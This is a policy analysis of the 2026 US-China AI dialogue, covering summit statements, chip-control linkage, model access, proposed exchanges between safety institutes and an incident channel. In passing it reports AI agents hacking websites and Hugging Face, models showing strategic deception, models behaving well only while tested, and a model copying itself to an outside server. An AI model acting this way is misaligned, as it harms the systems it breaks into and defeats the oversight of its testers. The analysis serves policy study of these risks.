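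The two governments have a more important disagreement about what the dialogue is for. Before the summit, Trump said that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes Xi, by contrast, as saying that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control. Kratsios then warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Two days after the summit statements, Guo called the dialogue an important pathway for "global AI for good and for all" and repeated that the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

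The two governments can compare ways to test models despite this disagreement, at least for a while, because the work requires neither a UN body nor a treaty. Kratsios could therefore tolerate the comparisons, and Guo could present them as a first step. The disagreement would matter more if someone proposed turning the results into common rules.

The Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian soon hinted at what Beijing hoped to discuss next. In its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, someone involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations says the two countries had little time in September, so they planned to take up concrete questions in November. The account expected them to work on a shared way of classifying and grading AI risks, and on procedures for reporting incidents. It also wanted AI governance included in broader exchanges, with more countries heard, which Kratsios would presumably resist.

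Testers would be most useful on the question of how to grade risks. Officials would have to decide, for example, which behaviors count as a serious loss of control. A diplomat would need technical advice on how much worse it is for a model to copy itself to an outside server than to ignore an instruction to stop, and on how to tell from the records what happened.

### Bessent's promise on testing

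On 10 November 2026, Bessent gave the clearest official statement yet on the kind of work the American institute does. He was addressing the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a nonprofit that promotes contact between the two countries, in New York. In his prepared text, which the Treasury released that day, he said the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes this passage. He also expected exchanges on keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

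Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes the rest of the speech, which covers AI along with tariffs, soybeans and coal. Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

The exchange of testing practices is so far an American expectation, and Bessent didn't say which American body would carry it out. The September statements mentioned views on risks and benefits, but not testing. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, who spoke at the same dinner, offered to expand cooperation in trade, science and culture. Its account of his remarks doesn't mention model tests. Beijing may well be willing, since Chinese researchers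 have asked for exchanges of this kind.

China Daily, a state newspaper, answered two days later with an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026). The editorial supported more dialogue and joint efforts against misuse. It also complained that the United States was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China, and called this a contradiction between words and deeds.

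### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) took from the Xinhua news agency, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

Bessent gave CNBC a much stronger version the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

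No written statement from the talks contains such an agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's remark about human control fits Bessent's claim, but it also fits a much vaguer conversation. Rediff (2026) puts the two versions side by side, and the Chinese one doesn't mention the military.

The two halves of Bessent's wording also set very different limits. A drone could not choose a target on its own if humans must be involved in *any* military decision, but it probably could if the limit covers only *major* actions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the presidents' aim but that someone must define which decisions humans have to make. Otherwise, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The Lima statement avoided this difficulty by covering one decision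 that everybody can identify.

Trump's own account was vaguer. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and said in a separate interview that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports both remarks and Trump's condition that the rules must not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". This is a change from September, when Trump was reluctant to add guardrails at all. But he named no specific guardrail, and in Shenzhen he repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

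### The session due in November

UDN reports that the next AI dialogue was set for 27 November and was being prepared through the trade consultation mechanism. The two teams had worked on the agenda and participant list, partly online. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a 24 November commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the session as scheduled for that month.

No public report has been found confirming that the session took place, so the attendance is also unknown. The advance accounts do not name the American institute or CnAISDA as participants. That doesn't rule out either one, because a delegation led by a finance minister can include technical staff without announcing them. The same applies to the September session, for which only the two chairmen's names are public. If a readout appears, its list of agencies will be more informative than the way it characterizes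 the talks.

Either government could claim that the November exchange had happened in some form, even if the technical session were delayed. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting itself would advance the dialogue, and Phoenix TV reported that the American side would pay particular attention to the subject there. The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

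### The argument over linkage

*Linkage* means that progress on one subject is made to depend on concessions in another. An explicit link would be an American offer to sell better chips if China restricts certain models. But subjects can also become linked without an offer, when one government takes a step that makes the other unwilling to talk.

MacCarthy and Schonander, who wrote for the Brookings Institution, don't want the talks linked to any other issue. They would keep chip export controls, Chinese access to American models and China's open-weight policy off the agenda. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Under this approach, each side explains how it identifies and reduces a particular risk, and the other adopts whatever it finds useful. Neither has to wait for the other or give anything in return for what it learns.

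Their agenda is modest. It starts with the risk that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also covers ordinary unreliability, such as defective code or a mistaken recommendation that could cripple critical infrastructure. Once the two sides have built up some trust, they might agree on red lines or on limits to what companies may release.

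This plan is attractive because people who disagree about nearly everything else could accept it. A member of Congress who wants to cut off China's supply of chips could still want Chinese engineers to know how to keep a model inside a test environment. The drawback is that the United States would give up its best leverage. If a Chinese practice frightened American officials and China saw no reason to change it, the officials would have nothing to offer in a parallel exchange.

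Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, also wants the talks to exclude export controls, but for quite different reasons. He thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. He would therefore combine a narrow dialogue with tighter controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible", as Domino Theory quotes him. In his view, a large lead would let the United States work out the safety rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. He expects an eventual agreement to put some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities.

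McGuire puts chip controls and the safety talks on separate agendas, but his plan still relies on the controls to produce a US lead that persuades China to accept constraints. A Chinese negotiator would surely notice that link. MacCarthy and Schonander have a different objection, that he treats the dialogue like an arms control negotiation when the two sides have barely begun to exchange information.

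Anthropic made a related argument for tighter controls in a policy memo that May. It argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products faster with less testing, and both governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make the reasoning wrong. Bessent seems to agree with part of it. He told CNBC in May that he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China had the lead that the United States had. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by The Straits Times, similarly thinks Trump has more freedom to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead.

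The history only weakly supports this idea. The United States was also ahead in 2025, when the dialogue lapsed. The difference in the spring of 2026 was a new model whose abilities alarmed people in both countries. A comfortable lead may make an American president more relaxed about talking, but it evidently isn't enough to make him start talks.

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA Group, doubts that the two halves of the Anthropic approach are compatible. He writes that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition will make a technical dialogue harder. He still hopes for more from the talks than MacCarthy and Schonander do. He wants a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines for areas including AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation and model theft. Including model theft would bring one of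 the bitterest commercial disputes into the talks.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the export controls in exchange for a safety pact. He regards the controls as "an act of aggression" that failed to stop China from building powerful AI. His proposal offers China something it wants, but the United States would be allowing chip exports, which are easy to count, in return for a safety promise that is hard to check. Chan considers any grand bargain very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

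Chinese scholars tend to discuss the relationship as a whole. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that economic ties are the anchor of the relationship and that the United States should take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it has introduced. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was more encouraging, saying that the presidents had already reached enough understandings and that working teams should now put them into practice. Neither made AI talks conditional on chips, but a scholar who shares He's view of economic ties would find it odd to treat a new chip restriction as irrelevant to cooperation on AI.

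In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would help both institutes know what to test for. But the talks would then cover each country's domestic rules, the area where Trump has shown the least interest in outside advice.

### Access to American models

Anthropic's models were an early test of whether the subjects can stay separate. After the April announcement, the company created Project Glasswing, which lets selected organizations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The project grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

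On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions on cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the American government sent the company an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

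Despite this, the negotiators held their first session that September, which is mildly encouraging for people who want separate tracks. It wasn't a very hard test, though, because the order restricted foreign access in general, which gave Beijing less reason to see it as aimed at China.

China treats access to Mythos as a safety question because a Chinese bank or power company could use the model to find its own weak points before an attacker does. Washington objects to giving a powerful hacking tool to a rival. Triolo calls access for Chinese institutions "politically radioactive" in the United States, and MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that it shouldn't be on the agenda. All three are probably right about the politics, but a narrower request might do better, such as asking American testers to warn China about a particular flaw without providing the model used to find it.

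### China's open weights

China's open-weight models are harder to leave out of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander advise the United States not to press China to abandon them. Almost all Chinese models are open, and Chinese companies have used that openness to spread their technology at home and abroad, so Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to hold China back on the pretext of safety. The United States would also be asking for something it doesn't ask of its own companies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praises open models for their "geostrategic value".

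Bessent wanted the talks in May to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. A criminal group can download an open-weight model, so talks that left out open weights would miss the easiest way for such groups to get advanced models.

MacCarthy and Schonander would let the experts work together on securing open models, for example on safeguards that still work after users modify a model. They describe this as an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from cooperation. The distinction between improving open models and restricting them is sensible, and engineers could probably maintain it, though politicians may find that harder. Beijing has recently begun to draft its own export limits, so it may be more willing to discuss the dangers of release than it was in July, provided that it still decides the limits itself.

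Bessent made the subject more difficult after Shenzhen by telling CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. His claim about attacks is wrong as a general statement, since OpenAI had acknowledged that its own agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American delegates arrive believing that only Chinese models are dangerous, Chinese delegates will have little reason to describe what their tests have found.

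### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The new rule covers *remote access*, in which a Chinese company rents time on chips in a data center outside China. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

The rule was a harder test than the order on Anthropic's models, because it affected Chinese developers directly and came at about the worst time for the summit's hosts. Xi still received Trump and greeted him at the airport, which Xi had not done for any foreign leader since taking power, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). He also repeated his call for coordination on AI safety. After returning home, Bessent said in the same interview that the presidents had agreed on military AI and that "the remote access has been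 curtailed".

So the two governments can keep talking while they fight over chips, at least at the level of presidents. Three things may have made this easier this time. China was hosting a major summit and wanted it to succeed. It also had a trade truce to protect, extended to 10 January 2027. And it seems less eager for the chips it is still allowed to buy. In January, Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, but Bessent says China has ordered few because it is trying to develop its own chips.

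Presidents can also keep subjects apart more easily than their staff can. Bessent and He Lifeng are responsible for both the trade talks and the AI dialogue. This gives the dialogue two powerful sponsors, but either could easily delay a technical meeting to show displeasure about chips. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides may prefer to build trust first on easier subjects such as farm trade. The trade officials held the first meeting of their new Board of Trade by video on 13 November, with an agricultural working group to follow.

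If the session planned for 27 November went ahead and participants discussed tests while the chip dispute was still fresh, that would considerably strengthen the case that the two governments keep the talks separate from the dispute. A postponement would be harder to interpret, because these governments have often run late for reasons unrelated to chips. The truce expires in January, which gives both sides another chance to bargain, and China could then ask for looser restrictions on remote access as part of a wider deal.

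## What could direct exchanges between the two institutes achieve?

CAISI and CnAISDA are the natural candidates for the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects. CnAISDA would have to bring testers from a member such as Shanghai AI Laboratory. The two sides' testers could find out fairly quickly whether their tests measure the same things and give the same results. Each side would also learn whom to call about a troubling model, though neither could stop its release.

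The possible contents of an exchange run from fairly harmless to very sensitive:

| Exchange | What would pass between the institutes | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms for risks | Definitions, translations, a scale of seriousness | People who know both languages and the subject |
| Risk management procedures | Who hears about a bad result, how fast, and what they do next | Officials who may describe their procedures to foreigners |
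| Test methods | Question designs, software, ways to organize a red team | Testers in the room |
| Test results | Scores, records of runs, warnings about particular models | Permission to disclose, and a rule on who sees the results next |
| Joint tests | One plan, two sets of runs and a comparison | A model and a test that both governments let their staff use |
| Access to unreleased models | A login, or a supervised visit | The developer's consent and probably a government license |

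Exchanges on even a harmless subject can go badly if the two sides have little common ground on it. Researchers have tried to identify the subjects where they have some.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements from both countries. They first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities), then used the results to find further search terms such as "existential risk". They preferred statements by officials and by the senior academics and company experts who advise them. Experts in both countries worried about AI escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. The Chinese material also listed content that violates "core Socialist values" among the main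 security risks.

Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they didn't try to be comprehensive. Their collection is good evidence that influential people in both countries worry about these risks, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) later made a more systematic comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They read 44 government and company documents in the original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. They went through the documents line by line and labeled 430 passages by the risk or method of governing AI that each discussed. Two of them then independently graded how far the countries agreed on each subject and discussed any differences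 between their grades.

| Agreement | On risks | On ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; users who know too little about a system | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, decisions nobody can explain, failure in unusual conditions | Evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, registration, watermarks |
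| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, controls on inputs, pilot projects |

The documents agree most strongly on the less frightening subjects. They have less in common on risk assessments than on model evaluations, so risk assessments may be a harder topic for a first meeting than they sound. This doesn't mean the institutes should avoid them. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the subjects with the most common ground aren't necessarily the ones where dialogue would do the most good.

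Despite "moderate" agreement on dangerous capabilities, the two countries differ in an important way on how to assess chemical risks. Both countries' documents mention chemical weapons, but CAICT's benchmark put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, and tested whether a model produced forbidden material. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model adds to what a would-be weapon maker could already find on the internet. A model that repeated textbook information about hazardous chemicals could therefore fail the Chinese test but pass the American one.

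The documents are also old. Siddiqui and colleagues collected them in April 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 come from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order, which Trump has since rescinded. Recent frameworks from China's TC260 have moved closer to American concerns about loss of control. Someone who repeated the study now might find more agreement on risks, but would have to analyze American policy almost from scratch.

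The people who would negotiate expect less from talks than the documents suggest is possible. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people from unofficial dialogues on AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for value and for the chance that official talks would make progress. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more optimistic about nearly everything. The topics that rated best on value and feasibility combined included chemical, biological and similar threats, biosecurity controls on models, and misuse by non-state actors.

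Kimmel, a former diplomat, found most of the thirteen through his own contacts, so the exact ratings don't mean much. But the gap between the groups is believable.

### Words and procedures

CISS, an international security center at Tsinghua University, proposes that the two governments use the categories of the International AI Safety Report, a survey by more than 100 experts. The report divides risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and harm to whole systems such as the economy. The center would start with misuse because the two countries' interests are closest there.

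Agreeing on categories is easier than agreeing on what terms mean. Kimmel warns that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean that it protects its users, or that it protects Chinese technology from foreigners. In 2015 both governments promised not to support the theft of trade secrets by hackers "with the intent" of helping their own companies. The promise didn't last, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

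The institutes could test a shared vocabulary before relying on it. Each could independently grade the same twenty incident descriptions for seriousness, and the two could then compare their grades. American testers would learn which Chinese *ānquán* results concern weapons and which concern politics, and Chinese testers would get a say in definitions that Washington might otherwise write alone. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar who insists on reciprocity, also worries that "AI security" could become an excuse to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. A short list of narrow terms would ease that worry more than a broad definition of AI risk.

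Americans might learn the most about procedures. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) argues that China has built a flexible system of registration, testing and technical standards without dramatically slowing innovation. Sheehan doesn't want the United States to copy the system, since much of it serves censorship, but he thinks Americans could learn from its procedures. In return, Chinese officials could ask how American developers use outside testers. In the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues read, American companies promised independent testing as a good in itself, while a Chinese company's white paper described it as an option for firms that can't do the testing themselves.

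The institutes could discuss how to protect model weights from theft, though they would have to keep to general practice, such as how many employees should be able to copy the weights. Documents from both countries call for this protection, and neither government wants a criminal gang to steal an advanced model. But a laboratory that explains its own defenses to a foreign institute also tells a foreign government how to get past them.

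CnAISDA couldn't hold this conversation alone. The CAC runs the filing system and TC260 writes the standards, so someone from one of them would need to attend.

### Test methods and results

Singer, one of the Carnegie researchers who traced CnAISDA's origins, compares model testing to crash tests for cars, but says the comparison soon breaks down because models change after release as developers update them and users discover abilities that nobody had noticed. He suggests that the two sides discuss how to organize red teams. For instance, they could compare how long attackers get with a model, what tools they have, and when they should stop.

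An even better subject might be models that recognize when they are being tested and behave well until the test ends. TC260 describes this problem in its latest framework. A solution would make each institute's other results more believable and reveal little about how to build a weapon.

Sheehan proposes sharing methods that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he writes, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. The numbers are only an illustration, since there is no common scale for safety and capability. Experts would have to judge each technique, and Sheehan would share only general approaches if the details seemed too risky. American research on frontier safety is more established, so China would probably gain more at first. But Chinese researchers are used to working with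 little computing power, and the poorly funded American institute could benefit from cheaper tests.

Sharing results is more sensitive than sharing methods because results concern particular companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 study covered 18 models and seven areas of risk, and found biological and chemical risks in most models and signs of strategic deception in several. The US institute has tested Chinese models in detail, and it could send a worrying result to Shanghai before publishing it. The developer might then fix the problem, and the Chinese side would get some expensive testing for free. Both institutes would need to promise not to use early results for publicity, a promise that Commerce Secretary Lutnick's boast about DeepSeek would have broken.

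*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that a first exchange of findings cover a failure that is already public. It proposes a technical briefing, with time for Chinese questions, on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Americans would be admitting a mistake before asking China about its own, which might make the Chinese side more forthcoming.

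### A hypothetical joint test

In late August, a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, but didn't explain how that would work. The following example is hypothetical and deliberately easy.

The institutes could run the same public test on the same open-weight model and compare scores. For example, they could use Inspect, the British software both sides already know, to run SALAD-Bench, the Shanghai laboratory's set of harmful requests, and count how often the model complies.

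The two institutes would need to choose carefully which model to test. DeepSeek is a poor candidate because the Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to remove its products from their systems, as Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports. The US institute might need an exemption because it belongs to a civilian agency. GLM-5.2 would be simpler, since the Americans have already tested it. Adding an American open-weight model would keep the exercise from looking like a trial of Chinese technology.

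Before starting, the teams confirm that they have identical copies of the weights. They also agree on the instructions to the model, the number of attempts, and how to decide whether an answer counts as compliance. Each team then works alone, and they exchange scores at a set time so that neither can adjust its own after seeing the other's.

Say the test has 100 requests, and the model complies with 50 in the American run and 58 in the Chinese one. Models answer with some randomness, so two careful teams will rarely get exactly the same score. If *p* is the average rate of compliance, *n* the number of requests, and each team makes each request once, the standard error of the difference is at most

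√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

In this example, the standard error of the gap between the two teams' results is about 7 percentage points. Chance alone would keep the gap within about 14 points roughly 19 times out of 20, so the teams would need to explain a gap of 25 points but not one of 8. With 400 requests, they could start investigating gaps at about 7 points.

If the scores agree, each institute learns that the other can set up a model and follow a plan. The Americans could then take a Shanghai result on a similar test more seriously without repeating the work, and the Chinese could do the same with an American result. They would still know little about the model's safety, because a developer can train a model on a public test, and both institutes would then get the same inflated score. They would also learn little about each other's honesty, because cheating would be hard to hide when both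 the test and the model are public.

A large disagreement would be more instructive. The Chinese team could run the test again with the Americans' exact setup. If it got the same score as the Americans, the difference in settings would explain the gap. This is quite plausible, given how much a single prompt changed GLM-5.2's mathematics results. If the scores still differed, the teams could compare the answers one by one. Similar answers with different grades would mean that the graders disagree about what is harmful, and the teams would need to revisit their shared vocabulary. Different answers would point to a technical fault, such as a difference in the software that runs the model.

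Engineers could do all this in a few weeks without trusting each other much. They could then try a harder test, such as one that gives the model tools and lets it act for several hours, where small differences in setup matter more.

### Unreleased models

The most valuable but least likely exchange would be for each institute to test the other country's models before release. Testing could reveal dangers while there was still time to fix or prepare for them.

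But the developer and its government would have to consent, and the US and Chinese governments already limit or plan to limit foreign access to some of their best models.

In a weaker version, each institute would test its own country's unreleased models by an agreed method and tell the other only the result, so no foreigner would have access to the models. But the other side would have to trust the result. Earlier joint tests could show that the tester was competent, but not that it was telling the truth about a model nobody else had seen. Even this version would require Beijing to first give a testing body access to unreleased models, and CAISI would need White House permission to share anything.

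### What the exchange is for

Supporters of an exchange disagree about what it should lead to. MacCarthy and Schonander think it is enough for the institutes to exchange practices regularly, without bargaining. They imagine something like what the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, calls a *trans-governmental network*, in which specialists from different governments meet frequently.

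In what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each side would also learn how seriously the other takes the problem. Without that knowledge, leaders will assume the other country is racing ahead recklessly. He doesn't expect trust, since an American can't simply believe a Chinese official who claims to test for a risk. But a few hours of detailed conversation usually make it clear whether anyone has thought hard about it.

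Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety work only in exchange for chips, because he thinks a half-hearted concession wouldn't solve such a difficult problem. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that parallel action may not be enough. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is even warier of commitments. In *AI Dialogue with China*, it favors talks but fears that finance ministries will turn them into formal frameworks that make good summit announcements. That fear is reasonable, since Bessent and He Lifeng run the dialogue.

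Triolo, by contrast, wants the talks to produce red lines. A red line against something such as AI-enabled attacks on hospitals is of little use until somebody can test whether a model can carry out such an attack, and this testing would be an obvious job for the institutes. They would have to agree on methods first, so Triolo's plan would begin much like that of MacCarthy and Schonander, who would leave red lines for later.

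McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, doubts that an exchange alone can produce the constraints he wants on both countries. He thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with AI, and won't accept limits as long as it believes it can catch up. Even if it did accept them, he argues, nobody could verify that it was keeping to them. He thinks tighter export controls could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, making China more likely to accept limits and to keep to them for fear of getting caught.

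The weak point in McGuire's argument is his prediction of how China would react. Kimmel observes that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind, and considers this the stronger parallel with AI. McGuire himself says China has long refused to accept substantive arms control with the United States. China was much the weaker power for most of that time. McGuire does grant that talks could build relationships and prepare for later negotiations, so he and Sheehan could support the same first meeting.

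The Center for American Progress proposes the most ambitious topic for the governments' talks, *pacing*, which means slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking Washington to support such efforts, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The think tank proposed five outcomes for September: an emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a joint declaration in favor of publishing safety research, and a statement by the two presidents. The governments agreed to a channel for incidents and a further meeting but announced nothing on pacing.

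Bessent had already said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress sees some hope in this, since he might change his mind if China did. Its proposal to publish research on *alignment* (making models do what people intend) and on keeping models under control would be easier to carry out. The center argues that American publication could be useful even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might build the methods into open-weight models that the whole world uses.

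Chinese proposals are mostly closer to Sheehan's than to McGuire's. AI Safety in China quotes Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, as calling a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferring "narrow, issue-specific" work. Her examples, nearly all of which an American engineer could accept, include technical exchanges on safety evaluation, talks on terminology, and scenario exercises in which the two sides work through an imaginary emergency together or in parallel.

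Xiao (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that as AI systems become more autonomous, a government may mistake another country's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Testers who know how such systems fail could help prevent that mistake, even if neither country changes its models. Xiao also asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival, which is much more than the exchanges would require.

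CCTV, in a less friendly post, asked for real security threats to be distinguished from mere technological competition, and for the United States to prove that any rules would bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington could largely meet the second demand, since it had already restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. But the American testing framework is secret, so CAISSI would have trouble proving to a Chinese visitor that the rules bind American companies.

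### Does talk without commitments change anything?

The history of US-China dialogues gives many reasons for skepticism. China suspended a series of military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon incident the following year, the American defense secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military didn't connect the call. Kimmel, who recounts both episodes, adds that either government may want talks as a way to avoid acting, because a dialogue looks responsible and delays binding rules. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* supports talks but warns that without common objectives they could become a "ritual airing of grievances".

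Supporters can point to talks that have lasted. Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have held unofficial meetings on AI and national security for five years, through two American administrations and a pandemic, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modeled partly on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. They find that such talks can survive when they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. An exchange between testers could meet all three conditions.

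Exchanges can survive without influencing anyone's work, though. The best evidence that testers can change each other's work without a treaty or other government promise comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which adopted British software and brought its choice of risks closer to that of British and American testers. But the software was public, so a skeptic could argue that publishing it was enough and meetings were unnecessary.

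Meetings can still add what publications leave out, such as which tests failed and why a team distrusts its own numbers. Participants also learn whom to ask. Meetings matter more now that American officials have told the US institute to stop publishing its assessments, though those officials may also stop its staff from talking. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that the "procedural value of communication" rises when the conditions for wider cooperation are missing. That is probably true in an emergency. An American tester who has already compared results with someone in Shanghai can ask a precise question, judge the answer, and spend less time working out whether the other person understands the problem.

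The unanswered call in 2023 suggests a limit to this. The line worked, but the Chinese military didn't connect the call, presumably for political reasons. A Chinese engineer whose superiors had forbidden contact wouldn't answer either, even if the last joint test had gone well. The contacts are therefore likely to help most with accidents that don't much embarrass either government, and least in a confrontation over Taiwan.

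Skeptics are right that an exchange won't restrain either country, but it could still be useful. It would take a few engineers' time, and within a year or so it should be possible to tell whether it was worthwhile. It would have been if at least one institute had changed a test because of something it learned from the other, and not if the delegates were still reading out statements about chips.

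## How would an AI incident channel work, and what would the institutes do in it?

An incident channel lets one government tell another that an AI system is out of control, or ask whether a strange attack comes from a system the other side has lost control of. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up, but neither government's statement defined an incident or named the people who would answer. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, called these "the real questions" in comments carried by The Straits Times. In Shenzhen two months later, Trump said that he and Xi hadn't discussed what minimal safeguards on AI would mean, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

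A line between the two governments is easy to install, but each can only pass on what it knows, and AI developers usually learn of an accident first.

### Older crisis lines

The usual model for an AI incident channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 that each would run one, and the two centers still exchange messages about arms control around the clock. In 2013 the two governments extended the centers' role to cyber crises (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Al-Sayed's *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026) describes short messages in a fixed format. Two governments have to agree beforehand on what such a message must contain, and Al-Sayed hopes this would make them work through the technical and organizational questions about AI as well.

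The United States and China announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in April 1998, according to an earlier War on the Rocks article, and their militaries have a separate link. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, logogram explains that these lines don't suit AI because the people who use them lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means, and the military link needs 48 hours' notice for a call. Beijing also left calls unanswered after the bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999 and the air collision near Hainan in 2001. In September the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

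### From the laboratory to the other government

A notice would have to get through five steps, and each country has parts of most of them:

| Step | United States | China | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company detects the incident | Voluntary advice on monitoring agents | A policy that directs developers to improve detection | Outsiders who can check that the monitoring works |
| The company reports it at home | Some state laws and voluntary reports | Duties in the AI regulations | A federal duty in America, and clear coverage of laboratory accidents in China |
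| Experts judge its severity | CAISSI and the NSA | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and others | A common scale, and a right for the Chinese experts to see company logs |
| Officials decide whether to notify | No publicly named official | Several agencies with overlapping powers | An agreed threshold and someone who can decide quickly |
| One government tells the other | An agreement to have a channel | The same agreement | A format, operators and a rule on who may see the notice |

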